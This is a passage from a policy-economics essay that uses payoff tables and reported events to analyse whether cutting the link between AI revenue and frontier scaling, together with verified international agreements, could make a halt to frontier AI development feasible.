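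For example, suppose installation costs 12 and today's models bring a business 10 a year. Next year's models would bring 30, but a system installed today would capture only a fifth of that improvement. Ignoring discounting, these are the gains over two years:

| | Install now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Models improve | 12 | 18 |
| Models stay the same | 8 | 0 |

A business should wait if it expects better models and install today's models if it expects none. Tewari does not model a halt, so applying this reasoning to one is an inference.

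A halt would also lose some sales. If installation cost 25, the business would wait for the better models and gain 5, but it would never buy if models stopped improving. A halt's effect on total sales is therefore uncertain. This effect is also smaller for customers who pay only for what they use and have little to install.

### Faster research as a reward

Even if nobody outside the company uses a stronger model, it can help the company build the next one. Cutting the link between sales and scaling would not remove this incentive to build stronger models.

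Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026, and that its average engineer shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025 (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). The company said the second figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated that an eightfold rise in code of equal quality would still imply that researchers' total output had more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree.

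METR researchers later spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

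The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

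Other companies expect similar gains. In the employees' letter about pacing, 1,224 signers wrote that the leading developers believe they could be close to automating AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

This reward is part of V, the value of being able to continue to later stages, in the formula for a self-funding stage. If the old product is safe, the next stage is worth ½ × (12 + V) − 10, which is positive when V is greater than 8. Suppose the developer intends to carry out later stages anyway, at a cost of 10 each, and success in the next stage would halve that cost. If it plans one later stage, success would save it 5, and it should still stop. If it plans two, success would save it 10, making the next stage worth 1.

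The best reply is that faster research is valuable only if the developer can use it. If a halt covers research and later training as well, the developer has no later stages to make cheaper, and V falls to zero. But a developer that expects the halt to end soon, or thinks it can do research in secret, still has something to gain. A rule that covered only product income would therefore fail against a company close to automating its research. The rule also has to restrict how companies use their models internally, which would be much harder for inspectors to observe than sales.

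### Military funding

A government may pay for frontier scaling because it wants power over other countries, whatever the models earn. Gan's model of an agreement between two countries contains no commercial income at all. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4, which the two would share equally if both paused or both raced. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. After subtracting the costs of development, each country's payoffs are:

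| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does, although both would gain 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing. Of this gain, 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from lower spending. *Agreements Have a Clock* acknowledges that the values it assigns to survival and control are not based on evidence, so the table illustrates the problem without measuring it.

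Inspections can make cheating less attractive than pausing. If a country that advances in secret is caught in time, its rival restarts, and both get a payoff of 1.0. Cheating then has a lower expected payoff than pausing if the chance of timely detection is above 32 per cent. A country that cheated anyway could still have a nearly 68 per cent chance of success.

Decoupling could make a halt slightly easier by shifting the cost of research to governments. Customers and private investors now pay for research that governments can also use. If companies stopped, a government that wanted to continue would have to fund the work itself, and its legislature could refuse. But a legislature that believed AI would decide a war would probably pay. Decoupling cannot remove this military motive, and the best response to it is an agreement that each side can verify.

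### Chips and cash that build up during a pause

Developers that keep selling products during a pause can save money and buy more chips. When the pause ends, they may move much faster than before. Researchers call this unused capacity an overhang.

In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. A developer that starts a year late could therefore follow its original research path with one eighth of its compute instead of half. It could use the rest for safety research or serving customers, but also to go faster.

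Developing AI faster after a pause can reduce the total danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of having a model in use, which grows with each month, from the danger of each step up in capability. A developer that resumes with more chips advances faster, so it spends fewer months at the later, more dangerous levels. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 per cent, even if safety research achieves nothing. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance, because the developer spends the pause with a more dangerous model in use.

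This result depends on the assumption that a step in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If a fast step is more dangerous than a slow one of the same size, the rush after a pause could cancel the benefit. The AI Futures Project raises this concern about compute left unused during an international agreement.

Growing compute also makes an agreement harder to maintain. A country that cheats late in a pause has more chips than one that cheats early, so it catches up sooner. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheats at the start, 8.61 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.74 months if it cheats after two years. Inspectors then have less time to detect cheating, so they need to check more often, which costs more. Eventually the inspections cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

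| Conditions | Last month at which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The countries start level, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |
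| The countries start level, and a six-month lead would be decisive | Never |

The planned pause in these examples lasts 36 months, so by this measure none of the agreements is sure to last to the end. With cheap monitoring, though, a country that started cheating after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the months are not forecasts. The examples still suggest that agreements need to become stricter over time, or to limit the number of chips as well as their use.

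Gan assumes that compute keeps growing no matter what developers do. During a long halt, companies would have less reason to buy chips, because they would need them only to serve customers. But Anthropic has already signed contracts whose payments rise steeply after 2027, so its capacity could keep growing for years.

If Anthropic's sales held at their level in the third quarter of 2026 and it could stop paying for research, it would also earn about $41 billion a year. After two years, it would have saved enough to restart research on a large scale without raising money from investors. The savings would not make the next model more profitable, but they would remove one check on a company that wanted to restart for other reasons.

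### Anthropic's delay and release pause

No frontier company has yet halted under a rule of this kind, but Anthropic has tried two small parts of one. When Amodei announced the training delay of at least six weeks on 30 November 2026, he said the company wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

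Anthropic also moved staff away from scaling. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

The pause in general releases is a separate measure. It is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

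The training delay slows scaling without restricting sales, as decoupling would. The release pause holds back sales of new models but does not slow scaling. Anthropic plans to use new frontier models in its own research after a 14-day wait, so a model that is not on general sale could still help build its successor. This fits the objection that stronger models reward their makers even without revenue.

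Anthropic's shares rose despite the delay, opening about 7 per cent higher that day and closing 15.9 per cent higher. Rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may have contributed. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a six-week delay also reduces the present value of a new model's income by only about 1 per cent. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how investors would respond to a halt with no end date.

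People disagree about how much the delay achieved. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's median estimate of the delay to dangerous capabilities was only two to three days, since the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Both can be right, because a company can lose six weeks on one training run, which matters in a race between products, while its other research makes up most of the lost progress. If so, a halt that covered only pretraining would accomplish very little.

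Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training earlier in the year, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. In August, OpenAI added safety measures for its Astra model after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. At the time, Anthropic argued that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed its planned safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So both companies have interrupted training while they had customers and rivals, although each did so briefly and on its own terms.

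Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a full pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. None of these reasons is about revenue, and only the first, which concerns foreign rivals, bears much on whether a pause is feasible. According to Buntz, Anthropic had said in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, so it seems to object less to having that ability than to using it now.

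Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious about an agreement. He thinks it should resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing its lead. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But Amodei prefers to continue on the assumption that careful engineering alone will make the risks acceptable, and Mowshowitz doubts that it will.

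The two sides therefore disagree mostly about China and about how hard it is to make AI safe. Neither argues that AI companies' revenue makes a pause impossible.

### Decoupled AI and the conditions for abandonment

The backers of abandoned programmes usually had to supply new money at short intervals, and could refuse. Decoupling does not restore this check, because developers keep their product income, and Anthropic also has the $81 billion from its share sale. A licensing system could replace the funder with a regulator whose permission each company needed before the next stage. Development would then stop unless the regulator approved it, just as work on the supersonic airliner ended when Congress failed to approve money for it. Without such a system, AI development continues when a legislature fails to pass a law.

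Many of the programmes also had a single decision-maker who could end them. Frontier AI has none, and separation would not create one, since the United States and China would both have to stop. Concorde survived because neither Britain nor France could easily withdraw from the project on its own. An agreement to halt AI would be easier to leave, and either country could end the halt by doing so.

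Outsiders could usually see that a programme's costs had risen or its benefits had fallen. For AI, the visible benefits are still growing, and METR's findings suggest that progress has accelerated. The main possible justification for a halt is the danger to the public, which does not appear in a developer's accounts. An accident could reveal that danger, as the breach did for Altman, but a government that waits for one may act too late.

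The condition that decoupling comes closest to meeting is that sales fall short of the cost of continuing. If every developer is under the same rule, the next stage in the example loses 4. If the rule also barred developers from selling the new model, the stage would lose the full 10. These results hold only while the rule is credible, because a developer that expects it to collapse will again include the income from a stronger model in its calculations.

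Existing models would meet many of the needs of businesses and other users, much as slower airliners did for passengers. But a patient waiting for a treatment that only a stronger model could discover would have no alternative, and neither would an army that fears a rival's AI.

Finally, the people who stood to lose from a cancelled programme usually lacked the influence to save it, whereas AI developers, their investors and their chip suppliers have a great deal. Decoupling would reduce developers' losses by protecting their current income, but it would not compensate shareholders who paid for expected growth or suppliers who expected to sell more chips. The industry is not united, though, since the 1,224 people who asked for the ability to pace development are employees of the companies that a halt would restrict.
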